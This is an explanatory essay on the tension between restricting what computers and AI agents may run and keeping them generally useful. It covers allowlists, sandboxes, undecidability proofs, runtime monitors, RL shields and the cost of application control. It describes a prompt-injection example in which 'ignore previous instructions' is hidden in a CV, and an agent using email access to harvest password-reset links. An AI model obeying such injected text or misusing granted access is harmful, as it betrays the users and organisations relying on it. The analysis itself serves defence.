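# Restricting what a system can run for safety and keeping it generally useful

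## What does it mean to restrict what a system can run?

A general-purpose system can carry out any task that someone can express as a program or an instruction, including tasks its makers never foresaw. The personal computer is the standard example, and smartphones, web browsers and AI agents come close. AI agents are AI models that act through tools, for example by running commands, browsing or sending messages. A system that runs whatever code people give it will also run code that wipes a disk or copies out private files, so owners, manufacturers and governments restrict what it can run. The strictest common restriction is pre-approval, which means no program may run and no action may be taken until someone or something has permitted it. People have long argued about whether pre-approval can make office computers safe without destroying the generality that made them useful, and they now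 have the same argument about phones and AI models.

### Why one machine can run any program

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that moves along a paper tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. Each table defines a different machine, such as one that adds numbers or one that prints the digits of π. Turing then designed a single "universal" machine that could do the work of all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* sets out the design step by step. Turing wrote the rule table of the machine to be imitated as a string of letters on one stretch of the universal machine's tape. Another stretch holds a record of what the imitated machine has done so far. The universal machine looks up the rule that fits the latest entry, works out the imitated machine's next move, writes it down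 as a new entry, and repeats. The same hardware can do a different job if the string is replaced with another machine's rules.

In today's terms the rule table is a program and the universal machine is a computer. Programs are then "themselves a form of data", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, and other programs can copy or change them. (Historians of computing reject the claim that Turing invented the computer, which had many parents, but his machine remains the usual model of what a computer can do.)

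Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) gives a small example. Suppose a computer's memory holds packets of ten digits, and one packet reads 6809430217. As an instruction, it tells the computer to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. The final 17 is the code for that operation. The same digits could also be the number 6,809,430,217. The digits alone don't determine which it is. The computer carries out the packet as an instruction if it reaches it while looking for its next instruction, and treats it as a number if another instruction points to it as something to add.

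It is hard to let data in and keep programs out when both arrive over the same channel. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, in *The Generative Internet* (2006), describes a network whose owner did manage a separation of this kind. In the early 1970s, AT&T's long-distance lines used a 2600-hertz tone to signal that they were idle, and customers found that they could make free calls by blowing a toy whistle from a cereal box, which produced the same tone, into the receiver. AT&T responded by moving its control signals out of the channel that carried voices, which it could do because the telephone network had the single purpose of carrying conversations. The internet delivers news to one person and a new news-reading program to another over the same wires, and Zittrain argues that separating the two would cripple it.

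Large language models, the text-predicting systems inside today's AI agents, blur the line further. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that gives a model a CV and an instruction to score it. A candidate may get the interview by hiding the words "ignore previous instructions" in the CV, followed by an order to approve it. This is called prompt injection, where an AI agent wrongly treats text in a web page, email or file as an instruction. Databases once had a similar flaw, which engineers fixed by separating commands from data. David C doubts that language models will ever be fixed as completely, because a model only predicts the next fragment of text and has no separate place for instructions.

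### Four things a restriction can act on

Suppose an accountant downloads a program that reads invoices and emails reminders to late payers. A cautious employer could step in at four points.

Restricting what a system can run could mean controlling *which programs start*. The system may run only the programs on an allowlist, or any program except those on a blocklist. (Older documents use the terms "whitelist" and "blacklist". Home Office Digital, in *Using racially neutral terms in technology* (2020), explained that the British government department had switched to "allow list" and "deny list" because the older words caused offence.) *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, which Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone wrote for the US standards institute NIST, describes an allowlist as a list of the applications and components that an organisation has authorised, which software then enforces on each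 machine.

The two lists treat known programs alike and differ over unknown ones. The accountant's program is new, so it is on neither list, and the blocklist lets it run while the allowlist stops it. That difference explains most of what people like and dislike about each. A blocklist has to be updated constantly because attackers can alter a program slightly to get past it. David C makes the same complaint about filters that look for known attack phrases in text bound for a language model, since an attacker can rephrase endlessly. An allowlist doesn't have to keep up with attackers in this way. The US National Security Agency's factsheet *Application Whitelisting Trifold* reports that allowlisting blocked most of the malware of its day, but also lists drawbacks, including regular upkeep of the list. The factsheet lists as an advantage that an administrator must install and approve each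 new application, though the accountant waiting for approval might consider that a drawback.

The employer could instead let the program start but limit what it can access. This is called confinement, and the enclosed space where the program runs is a sandbox. The invoice program, for instance, might be allowed to open only one folder. This follows the principle of least privilege, which says that each program or user should get only the access its task needs. David C recommends a version of this for AI agents, in which a model reading text from an outside party has its powers reduced to those that party would have. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should not have tools that nobody would give the stranger.

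A finer control applies to *single actions*. The program runs and can reach the mail server, but a monitor inspects each message before it leaves and stops the ones that break a rule. An AI agent may need a person to confirm each payment.

Lastly, the employer could decide *who may use the system*, and let the accountant but not the temporary staff run the program. Driving licences work this way, and Zittrain observes that the state can revoke a licence and enforce the ban fairly cheaply. He also imagined a "license to code", under which every program would need an identifiable author and a government could withdraw permission from the program or the author.

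These controls can be combined freely, and "locking down" a device may mean using any of them. They reduce the device's usefulness by different amounts. A sandbox lets an unknown program run with limited access, while an allowlist keeps it from starting at all.

### Usefulness as generativity

To judge how much usefulness a restriction takes away, we need an account of usefulness that includes uses nobody has thought of yet. Zittrain calls this generativity, a technology's "capacity to produce unprompted change driven by large, varied, and uncoordinated audiences", and breaks it into four criteria.

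Leverage is how much effort a technology saves, and over how many tasks. A sharp knife has more leverage than a dull one, and a Swiss Army knife has more than a plain one. Adaptability is how easily the technology can be put to other uses, with or without modification. A ploughshare is excellent for planting but poor for nearly everything else, while writing paper can also wrap fish. Ease of mastery is how little skill people need to adopt and adapt the technology. Children can fold paper in preschool, but few adults can fly an aeroplane, let alone modify one. Accessibility is how easily people can obtain the technology and the knowledge to control it. Price, taxes, regulation and secrecy reduce accessibility.

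Pre-approval mostly reduces accessibility. Zittrain's example is the TiVo, a digital video recorder containing an ordinary computer that ran Linux, a freely modifiable operating system. It had the leverage and adaptability of a personal computer, and its owners loved it, but it ran only the programs its maker chose. He calls such a device an information appliance. By contrast, he considers Microsoft Windows highly generative, even though its source code was closed, because anyone could write a program for it and any owner could install that program without asking Microsoft. The dispute over pre-approval is therefore separate from the one between free and proprietary software.

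Generativity has no unit, and Zittrain offers no way to add up the four criteria, so we can say that a PC is more generative than a TiVo, but not by how much. The concept also doesn't separate good uses from bad. Zittrain says explicitly that a machine strangers can easily reprogram is generative for virus writers too.

### The wheel, the car and the computer

The best-known case against restricting computers is *The Coming War on General Computation*, a 2011 talk by the writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow. He begins by explaining how legislators, who are rarely engineers, manage to make decent rules about technology. They ask whether a rule will work and whether it will damage much else. Their rule of thumb for judging the damage is that specialised technologies are bundles of features, and that a feature can usually be removed without much harm to the rest.

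If someone proved that hands-free phones made driving dangerous, a legislature might ban them from cars. People could dispute the evidence, but nobody would say that a car without a hands-free phone was no longer a car. Wheels are harder to restrict. Bank robbers use them to escape, but no legislature would order a redesign, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers. Wheels are so useful that even during an epidemic of robberies, people would look for another remedy.

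Doctorow argues that making a computer that cannot run spreadsheets is harder than making a car without a phone, though the two requests can sound equally modest. A computer can run any program, and nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except those that someone dislikes. Manufacturers instead build "appliances", which Doctorow describes as complete computers with spyware already installed to watch the owner and block forbidden programs. He gives the example of software that Sony put on six million music CDs, which hid itself from the computer's owner and shut down programs that tried to read the songs.

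He takes the fears seriously. He mentions plans for converting rifles to automatic fire and 3D printers that might one day produce drug laboratories, and admits that some programs will alarm even him. But he still expects bans on programs to fail, as he thinks bans on copying music did, and to leave surveillance in place.

The technical half of Doctorow's argument follows closely from Turing. Deleting one program from a universal machine doesn't reduce what the machine can do, since someone can write the program again in another form, so a ban needs a guard program that keeps running. The other half, that the guard must be spyware, is less well supported. A company that puts an allowlist on its own computers has no need to hide it from itself, and Doctorow ends by asking that people be able to set policy on their own devices and shut down whatever works against them. So he objects largely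 to guards controlled by someone other than the owner. His analogy between computers and wheels also applies most to restrictions that sort programs into permitted and forbidden. It applies less to a sandbox, which can let any program run while limiting what the program can access.

Zittrain values openness about as highly but draws nearly the opposite practical lesson. He worries that defenders of open computers will leave security unsolved, and that ordinary users will then give up openness on their own. In 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, nearly halted many of the internet's roughly 60,000 computers. The engineers issued patches and called for better ethics, because any thorough fix would have defeated the network's purpose. By 2003 the Slammer worm could infect 90% of a certain kind of Microsoft server within fifteen minutes. In Zittrain's view, an attacker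 can take over any PC whose owner can install new code without understanding it, so no single vendor's bugs explain the problem.

People who are tired of viruses will buy a safer device that runs less software. They will tend to undervalue inventions that do not exist yet, because they cannot judge them when choosing a device. Each such purchase also leaves fewer potential users for unapproved software, so developers have less reason to write it. In *The Future of the Internet*, Zittrain used the new iPhone as his example. Thirty years after introducing the Apple II, which anyone could program, Steve Jobs was selling a phone that ran only what Apple put on it and telling buyers, "You don't want your phone to be like a PC." Zittrain conceded that for many people Jobs was exactly right.

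Zittrain therefore wants some limits, chosen to do the least harm to generativity. For example, he suggests a computer that switches between a "safe" mode and an "experimental" one. His argument is a forecast about what buyers will do, so only evidence about buyers can settle it. Still, the wheel analogy doesn't address it, because Doctorow compares a restricted computer with an open one and assumes the open one will stay on sale.

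### Two ways to be wrong

A gatekeeper that decides which programs may run can make two kinds of mistake. Let S be the set of safe programs and A the set the gatekeeper approves. Ideally the two sets would be identical, but by a theorem that grew out of Turing's 1936 work, no checker can achieve this for every possible program. Harm comes from false acceptances, which are programs in A but not in S (A \ S). Usefulness is lost through false rejections, which are programs in S but not in A (S \ A).

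Suppose a checker screens 10,000 new programs, of which 100 are harmful, and stops 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. It lets five harmful programs through and refuses 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Even with these low error rates, more than four in five of its 590 refusals are mistakes, because harmless programs are so much more common. The table compares the checker with two lists applied to the same programs: an allowlist of 50 that someone has vetted correctly, and a blocklist of 60 already known to be harmful. All the figures are invented for illustration.

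| Gatekeeper | Harmful programs that run (A \ S) | Harmless programs refused (S \ A) |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | 5 | 495 |
| Allowlist of 50 | 0 | 9,850 |
| Blocklist of 60 | 40 | 0 |

Counting programs does not show which gatekeeper is best. Suppose each harmful program would do damage *h* and each harmless one is worth *v*. The checker prevents 95*h* of damage and forfeits 495*v* of value, so it is a net benefit when *h* is more than about 5.2 times *v*. But programs are not equally valuable. If 494 of the refused programs are worth *v* each and the last is the first spreadsheet, worth 10,000*v*, then *h* must be more than about 110 times *v*. Damage also varies, and one worm like Slammer among the five harmful programs that got through could do more damage than the 95 that the checker stopped would have done.

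False rejections may fall most heavily on programs by amateurs, some of which turn out to be important. When Zittrain wrote, Windows warned users about any program that lacked a digital certificate from a recognised authority, and he thought that users who could not judge the warning would often turn down "perfectly good software". A hobbyist with an unusual idea is less likely to have a certificate than an established company, yet in Zittrain's history of the PC, amateurs wrote important programs that firms had overlooked.

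The value of a refused program is also very hard to observe. Apple's iTunes once let people stream their music to others over the internet, until Apple removed the feature in an update. Zittrain thinks it could have helped podcasting spread, because listeners could have shared their favourite broadcasts. With the feature gone, nobody can find out how much it would have helped.

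## Can a checker admit every safe program and stop every unsafe one?

A perfect checker would read any program, finish in a finite time and approve exactly the safe ones, so that the approved set A equals the safe set S. No such checker can exist, and the proof is short. The proof alone doesn't establish that safety must reduce usefulness, because there are other ways to control a program than judging it before it runs, and for some rules they only slow the program slightly.

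### Why no perfect checker exists

The proof starts from the halting problem. No program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt or run forever. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist.

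To get from halting to safety, pick one forbidden act, such as wiping the disk, and call a program safe if it never does this on any input. Suppose a perfect checker C exists. For any program M and input w, we can build a new program T that works as follows:

1. T ignores whatever input it receives.
2. T simulates M running on w inside its own memory, so nothing M does reaches the real disk.
3. If the simulation ever finishes, T wipes the disk.

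Turing's universal machine guarantees that the simulation is possible. If M halts on w, T wipes the disk and is unsafe. If M runs forever, so does the simulation, and T is safe. We could therefore use C's verdict on T to tell whether M halts on w, for any M and w. No program can do that, as we have just seen, so C cannot exist either.

Suppose, for example, that M searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. T is then unsafe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, unsolved since 1742, is false. A perfect checker would settle the conjecture by inspecting a few lines of code. It would do the same for every other conjecture that a computer could refute with a single counterexample.

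Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to almost any question about behaviour. Let P be a property that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and suppose that some programs have P and others lack it. Then no checker can decide P for all programs. To prove this, suppose that a program that only loops forever lacks P. (If it has P, use "not P" instead.) Pick any program Q that has P. Given M and w, build a program that silently simulates M on w and, if the simulation finishes, behaves exactly like Q. The new program has P exactly when M halts on w, so a checker for P would solve the halting problem.

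Questions outside these conditions can be easy. A checker can measure a program's length, which is a fact about its text. It can also decide whether a program always halts within 100 steps. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), point out that a program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time, so the checker can try every possible input up to that length.

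### The same proof for AI agents

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) applied this construction to AI agents with fixed permissions in *SoK*, a December survey of agent security. They asked whether a verifier could establish, for any agent, that it will never generate actions that break its permissions, whatever its input. Their counterexample is an agent whose standing instructions tell it to ignore all outside instructions, simulate M on w, and delete the computer's root directory if and only if M halts. A verifier that judged every such agent correctly would solve the halting problem. The proof needs agents that can run any program, and Shi and colleagues cite work showing that agents with external memory and repeated tool use can do so.

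They then considered permissions that depend on context. Checking only the next action can miss a plan, because a harmless command that lists a directory's files may prepare for one that deletes them all. Checking the whole sequence in advance requires simulating the agent, which raises the halting problem again. Shi and colleagues conclude that static access controls are "structurally incapable" of governing agents.

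The theorem doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Nobody can verify in advance that an arbitrary agent will never *attempt* the deletion, but an operating system can refuse the deletion without knowing whether M halts. Another of their examples is more worrying and has little to do with undecidability. An agent with permission to read email could use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to find password-reset links. Both uses fall within the permission, so even perfect enforcement could not allow one and block the other.

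### What a virus needs in order to spread

Fred Cohen, who introduced the term "computer virus" to research in 1984, was among the first to ask what undecidability means for ordinary users. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), the journal version of his work, defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Cohen proved that no detector is perfect by describing a program that contains the detector, runs it on itself, and infects other programs only if the verdict is "not a virus", so the verdict is always wrong.

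Cohen's definition of a virus also covers useful programs. A compiler, which translates source code into runnable programs, counts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Cohen also sketched a virus that asks the user's permission and then compresses programs, which he thought could save more than half the space they took up. A flawless virus detector would still reject both, so some false rejections would come from the definition of "virus" rather than from the detector's mistakes.

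As detection could not be perfect, Cohen looked for the features of a system that let infection spread. He found that a virus depends on users sharing information, on recipients being able to pass it on, and on the machine's ability to treat any data as a program. Only systems that limit these can offer protection:

| Protected system | Why infection stops | What users give up |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Nothing crosses from one user to another | Everyone else's work |
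| Limited sharing and limited onward flow | Infection can travel only so far | Files that have passed through too many hands |
| No general interpretation | Incoming data can never act as a program | Writing and running new programs |

Cohen thought only limiting sharing and limiting onward flow had much practical interest. He considered isolation unacceptable to people who want to benefit from others' work, and generality a requirement of "virtually any system with real usefulness in a scientific or development environment". He allowed that a system with a fixed function, such as one that can only display mail, may not need generality.

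Limiting the flow of information can also block harmless files. In one scheme that Cohen described, each file carries a number, its distance, that counts how many times people have shared it, and the system refuses files above some threshold. If a process at distance 2 reads a file at distance 8, the process moves to distance 9, and everything it writes afterwards is at distance 9 or more, even if it contains nothing from that file. Because distances can only rise, more and more harmless files become unreadable. Cohen argued that any imprecise policy of this kind pushes a system towards isolation, while exact tracking is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast general method for it.

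The argument for this slide assumes that nobody ever lowers a number. Cohen himself suggested that testing and verification should be able to move information back to a more trusted level. An organisation could therefore halt the slide by re-examining its files, though this would take work.

In 1983 Cohen hid a virus in a new graphics program and announced the program on a Unix system's bulletin board. In five trials, all with permission, the attacker gained every privilege on the system within an hour, and once within five minutes. The virus exploited no bug and only needed people to run a program that someone else had offered them, as they did every day. The administrators then banned further experiments, including planned changes that could have helped trace viruses. Cohen objected that a ban like this blocks only legitimate work, because only trustworthy users obey it.

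### Watching a program while it runs

An execution monitor does not need to predict what a program will do. It watches the program run step by step and stops it just before it breaks a security policy, which is a precise statement of which behaviour is unacceptable. A monitor can handle the program T from the proof above by letting its simulation run for any length of time and stopping T if it is about to wipe the disk.

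Such a monitor can observe only the steps the program has taken so far in this run, not what it will do next or what it would have done with different input. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that monitors can therefore enforce only *safety properties*, which are policies that a run can break only by doing some definite bad thing at a definite point. More exactly, if a run σ breaks the policy, then for some number i, every run that starts with the first i steps of σ also breaks it.

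"Never open the payroll file" is a safety property, but "Every request eventually gets an answer" isn't, because an answer could still come after any wait, so the monitor would never be right to step in. "The contents of this file must not influence any message" isn't one either. To tell whether a message depends on the file, the monitor would have to compare this run with one in which the file was different.

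Schneider's best-known example is a policy that forbids a program from sending messages once it has read a file. An automaton with two states is enough to enforce it:

| State | Program tries to read a file | Program tries to send a message | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allow, and change state to "file read" | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Stop the program | Allow |

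Suppose the accountant's invoice program starts by opening its settings file to look up a font size. The automaton moves to "file read". The program then asks its maker's server for the number of the latest version, and the monitor shuts it down, although the request contains nothing from any file. The payment reminders have no chance either, since the program must read the invoices before it can write to anyone. (Designers of AI agents face the same choice over what an agent may send after reading private data.)

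The automaton enforces its policy perfectly. It blocks the harmless request because somebody chose "no sending after reading" as a substitute for "no leaking". Schneider notes that monitors said to control information flow always rely on a stricter substitute like this. The substitute can also allow leaks if whoever wrote it overlooked a way to send messages, and some ways may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Making a policy stricter never allows a new violation, so a designer who cares only about safety has no reason to stop before forbidding everything.

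*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" because it can refuse logins, but it can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", even though this is a safety property, because it can't stop time from passing. The paper also shows that a computer can always work out whether a policy is enforceable if a finite automaton describes it, but not if the description uses context-free grammars, which can express more policies.

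Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), proved that monitors that can suppress a program's actions or insert new ones can enforce every reasonable safety property and some other policies too. For example, an ordinary monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver. A monitor that can hold actions back could keep the payment until delivery and then release it. But the seller may be waiting for the money before delivering. Ngo, Massacci and colleagues, in *Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs* (2015), make the more general objection that programs that interact with the world often can't continue while a monitor is holding back their last action.

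### Secure and precise enforcement

Ngo and colleagues call enforcement *secure* if every program that runs under it complies with the policy, and *precise* if it doesn't significantly change the behaviour of programs that already comply. Other authors call these properties soundness and transparency. A secure gatekeeper makes no false acceptances, and a precise one makes no false rejections. By Rice's theorem, a checker that examines programs before they run can't be both secure and precise for most policies about behaviour, but a monitor often can.

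Hamlen and colleagues compared checking and monitoring with a third method, rewriting, in which a tool changes a program before it runs. The rewritten program must always obey the policy, and it must behave equivalently to the original if the original already obeyed it. The table shows which policies each method can enforce both securely and precisely. Only checking can enforce a policy that rejects every program, because the other two methods must leave some acceptable program to run.

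| Method | Policies it can enforce | Example | Beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking in advance | Those that an algorithm can always decide | The program halts within 100 steps | The program never writes to the boot sector |
| Monitoring | Certain safety properties, including all that checking can enforce except the policy that rejects everything | The program never writes to the boot sector | A secret file's existence never affects the program |
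| Rewriting | All that monitoring can enforce, and some others | A secret file's existence never affects the program | The program halts on at least one input |

Hamlen and colleagues model the boot sector, the part of a disk from which the computer starts, as the first 512 cells of memory. No checker can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever write there, but a monitor only needs to catch the attempt. In the secret-file example, an administrator wants to hide the existence of a file in a folder whose contents a program may list. A monitor would need information about how the program would have behaved without the file. A rewriter doesn't need this information, because it changes the program so that every listing leaves the file out. If the program would have ignored the file, its behaviour stays the same.

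Checkers remain useful because they can enforce a stricter policy than the real one. If the policy is that a program must eventually halt, a checker can accept only programs that halt within 100 steps. Such a checker is secure but not precise, because it rejects a program that halts after 101. Checking also finds problems before the program starts and doesn't slow it down. A monitor usually does slow the program down, and it may detect a violation halfway through a job and have to undo the work already done.

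Precision can also improve when a mechanism gathers more information. For example, noninterference is the policy that secret inputs must never affect public outputs. Detecting a violation requires comparing two runs that have the same public inputs but different public outputs. Ngo and colleagues proved that a monitor that can run extra copies of a program on other inputs can enforce a wide range of such policies securely and precisely, provided the program always responds to each input in finite time. Under noninterference, the invoice program could request its version number, because the request would be the same whatever the files contained. It still couldn't send reminders, because their text depends on the invoices. The accountant would need a policy that lets each customer's balance go to that customer, and someone would have to write it, because no enforcement mechanism can supply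 it.

### The least restrictive supervisor

Much more is possible when a system has a finite number of states and its designer has an accurate model of it. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes a machine that moves between states through events. A supervisor can disable *controllable* events, such as starting a motor, but not *uncontrollable* ones, such as a breakdown. It must keep the sequence of events within a given set K of acceptable sequences.

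A supervisor that disabled everything it could would often succeed, so the theory also requires it to allow as much as possible (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018, *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*). Ramadge and Wonham proved that there is a single best answer. A set of sequences is controllable if, whenever a sequence in it can continue with an uncontrollable event, the longer sequence is also in the set. Merging two controllable sets inside K gives another controllable set, because every sequence in the merged set came from one of the originals, and uncontrollable events keep it inside that original. Merging all the controllable sets inside K gives the largest one. A supervisor that permits exactly this set forbids only what any successful supervisor would have to forbid.

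Suppose a robot starts in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor and can step left or right. Cell 5 is a drop. Cell 4 is slippery, so a robot that arrives there may slide into cell 5, and the supervisor can't prevent the slide. We can find the least restrictive supervisor by working backwards from the drop. Cell 5 is bad, and so is cell 4, because an uncontrollable event leads from it to cell 5. Cell 3 is fine, because the robot leaves it only by stepping, and the supervisor can forbid a step. No other cells are bad, so the calculation ends. The supervisor forbids the step from 3 to 4 and allows every move among cells 1, 2 and 3.

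A supervisor that also forbade the step from 2 to 3 would be just as safe, but would needlessly take away cell 3. One that forbade only the step from 4 to 5 would fail, since the robot could still slide. Ramadge and Wonham's own example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms with one-way doors, one of which nobody can close. The animals must never meet and must always be able to return to where they started. The least restrictive supervisor lets either animal leave its home room, and once one has left, it keeps the other at home.

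The computing time grows polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of machines. Ten machines with five states each have almost ten million joint states. Wonham and colleagues also report that a single best answer may not exist when the supervisor can't see every event. Rules about endless behaviour cause a similar problem. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game*, a 2020 paper, gives an example in which the supervisor must eventually forbid a loop but may first allow it any number of times. For every such supervisor, another that allows one more round is more permissive, so there is no most permissive supervisor.

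### Shields in reinforcement learning

Researchers now use the same idea in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, and some trials do damage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield as a module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. The learning method can stay mostly the same. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as having to leave permitted actions unchanged, which is again the requirement of precision.

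In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) explain how to compute a shield when outcomes depend on chance. For each action in each state, their software calculates the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if this risk is at or below a chosen threshold. It can hide unsafe actions from the learner beforehand, or let the learner choose and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one.

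Suppose the robot in the corridor slides on one in ten visits to cell 4 and can otherwise step back out. The step from cell 3 to cell 4 has a risk of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.05 forbids it and a threshold of 0.2 permits it. But the threshold applies to each step separately. With the threshold at 0.2, a robot can keep returning to cell 4, and after ten visits its chance of having fallen is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A designer who raises the threshold to make the robot more useful therefore also has to consider how often it will take the risk.

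Pranger and Könighofer tested shields in two small grid worlds and averaged the results over five runs. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling in. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 both led to high rewards early in training with few falls. The agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the second world, the agent had to avoid an adversary that patrolled a fixed route. With a shield that allowed no risk, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the agent without a shield never learned to avoid the adversary and its reward stayed low.

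The restriction made these agents more useful, because they could spend their training on the task instead of on discovering dangers. But the conditions were favourable, because the software generated the shield's model directly from the grid world, which made it correct by construction. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that building a model for a realistic environment can take a lot of effort, and that their current method works only for small state spaces.

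Other researchers are trying to build shields without a ready-made model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns a model from sampled moves and builds the shield on it. The paper reports both reward and how often the agent follows the safety rule. The method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* keeps updating the shield as new data arrive. This creates a trade-off between safety and exploration, because an agent that never tries a forbidden action can't discover that it was safe, and a mistaken ban can last indefinitely.

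### Does undecidability make the tradeoff unavoidable?

Because safety is undecidable, no checker can admit every safe program and stop every unsafe one. A checker that stops every unsafe program must therefore refuse some safe ones. If it also always gives an answer, it must refuse *infinitely* many, because if it refused only finitely many, adding those to an allowlist would make it perfect. The argument that undecidability makes a tradeoff unavoidable goes further and concludes that usefulness must suffer.

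But the theorem doesn't show whether anyone wants the refused programs. It covers all programs, including infinitely many equivalent versions of each one and infinitely many variants of T, which nobody needs. When a checker refuses a program it can't judge, the author can submit a version that is easier to judge. Some systems ask authors to attach a proof of safety or write in a restricted language for this reason.

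For some policies, rewriting programs removes almost all of the loss. To enforce the rule against writing to the boot sector, for example, a tool can insert a small monitor into every program, and a checker can accept only programs that have passed through the tool. This checker is secure and simple, because it only has to recognise the inserted code. It refuses every program in its original form, even the safe ones, but it accepts a rewritten version of each safe program that does the same job somewhat more slowly. Users therefore lose no function, even though the question of which programs obey the rule is undecidable.

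Even a decidable question can be hard to answer. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could follow a program through its states until it halted or repeated a state. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with nearly 2,500 digits. The practical obstacle is often time, which a theorem about machines with unlimited memory doesn't measure.

Tradeoffs also arise where everything is decidable. A person can work out the best supervisor for the five-cell corridor by hand, but the robot still loses the use of cell 4. The loss would be serious if the only charging point were there, and no supervisor could avoid it without risking a fall. The designer could reduce the loss by changing the corridor, for example by putting a rail in front of the drop.

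The supervisor also needs a description of what is acceptable, which Ramadge and Wonham take as given. For the corridor, the description is "stay out of cell 5". It is much harder to write one for an agent that should read email to summarise meetings but not to collect password-reset links. If the description is too strict, even the least restrictive supervisor will forbid harmless actions.

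## What does an approved list of programs cost an organisation?

An allowlist avoids the problem of judging unknown programs, but staff must build the list, revise it whenever software changes, and help people whose programs won't start. The amount of work depends mostly on how often a computer needs to run something new, which is far more often for a programmer's laptop than for a shop till.

### From inventory to enforcement

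*Application control*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, sets out the usual procedure for office computers. An organisation first works out which programs it needs, starting with those on exposed machines such as laptops and mail servers. It then runs the control software in audit mode, which records everything that starts but blocks nothing. Administrators write rules from this record and correct them over several rounds before switching to enforcement mode, which blocks anything without a matching rule.

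The trial period catches many mistakes, but it records only the programs people run during it. If the accountant uses a tax program once a year, a month of logging will probably miss it, and the organisation may not discover the omission until the day the return is due.

The *AWL Strategic Planning Guide* from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, therefore puts a stage between logging and full blocking. In this stage, a user whose program won't start can contact the support desk, which lets it run and passes a record to the people who write the rules. In the final stage, the user can only appeal formally. If the accountant's program were wrongly blocked, she might need only a phone call in the middle stage but lose a day's work in the final one.

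### What each kind of rule breaks

A rule must identify the programs it allows. The strictest rules use a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, which changes if any part of the file changes. Other rules allow any program with a particular publisher's digital signature, or one with the right name in the right folder. Windows can also allow any program that a designated installation tool, called a managed installer, puts on the machine.

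| Rule | When the program is updated | What else it may let in |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Every changed file needs a new entry | Almost nothing |
| Publisher signature | Keeps working if the publisher signs the new files | The publisher's other programs, and malware signed with a stolen key |
| Path and file name | Keeps working if the names and folders stay the same | Any file that someone can place there under that name |
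| Managed installer | Works if the tool delivers the update, but may fail if the program updates itself | Anything the tool installs |

Jonas, Herley and colleagues (2011), in *A Large-Scale Study of File Prevalence*, show how quickly a list of hashes goes out of date. They installed two versions of Chrome whose version numbers differed only in the last digit. Of the 64 files in each version's folder, 63 had new hashes, although their names and sizes matched and they almost certainly did the same job. An organisation that listed Chrome by hash would have had to approve those 63 files again. Chrome also created a new folder for each version, so a rule that named the exact folder would have stopped working, and an administrator would have had to trust the parent folder instead.

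New Zealand's NCSC advises organisations to start with hashes and loosen the rules if the upkeep becomes unmanageable, as it expects for software with monthly patches. Each step away from hashes blocks fewer legitimate programs by mistake but may let more unapproved ones run. A path rule, for example, gives little protection if users have administrator rights, because they can put any file in the trusted folder. Organisations that want rules that are easier to maintain therefore often have to remove those rights, which further restricts what people can do with their computers.

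Approving files by their signatures can block legitimate ones, because not all of them are signed. Shen (2017), in *Endpoint Protection*, a discussion among university security staff, complained that an allowlisting product had blocked scripts and program components from Microsoft because they were unsigned. A valid signature also doesn't prove that a file is safe. The Stuxnet worm included a component signed with a key belonging to the hardware maker Realtek.

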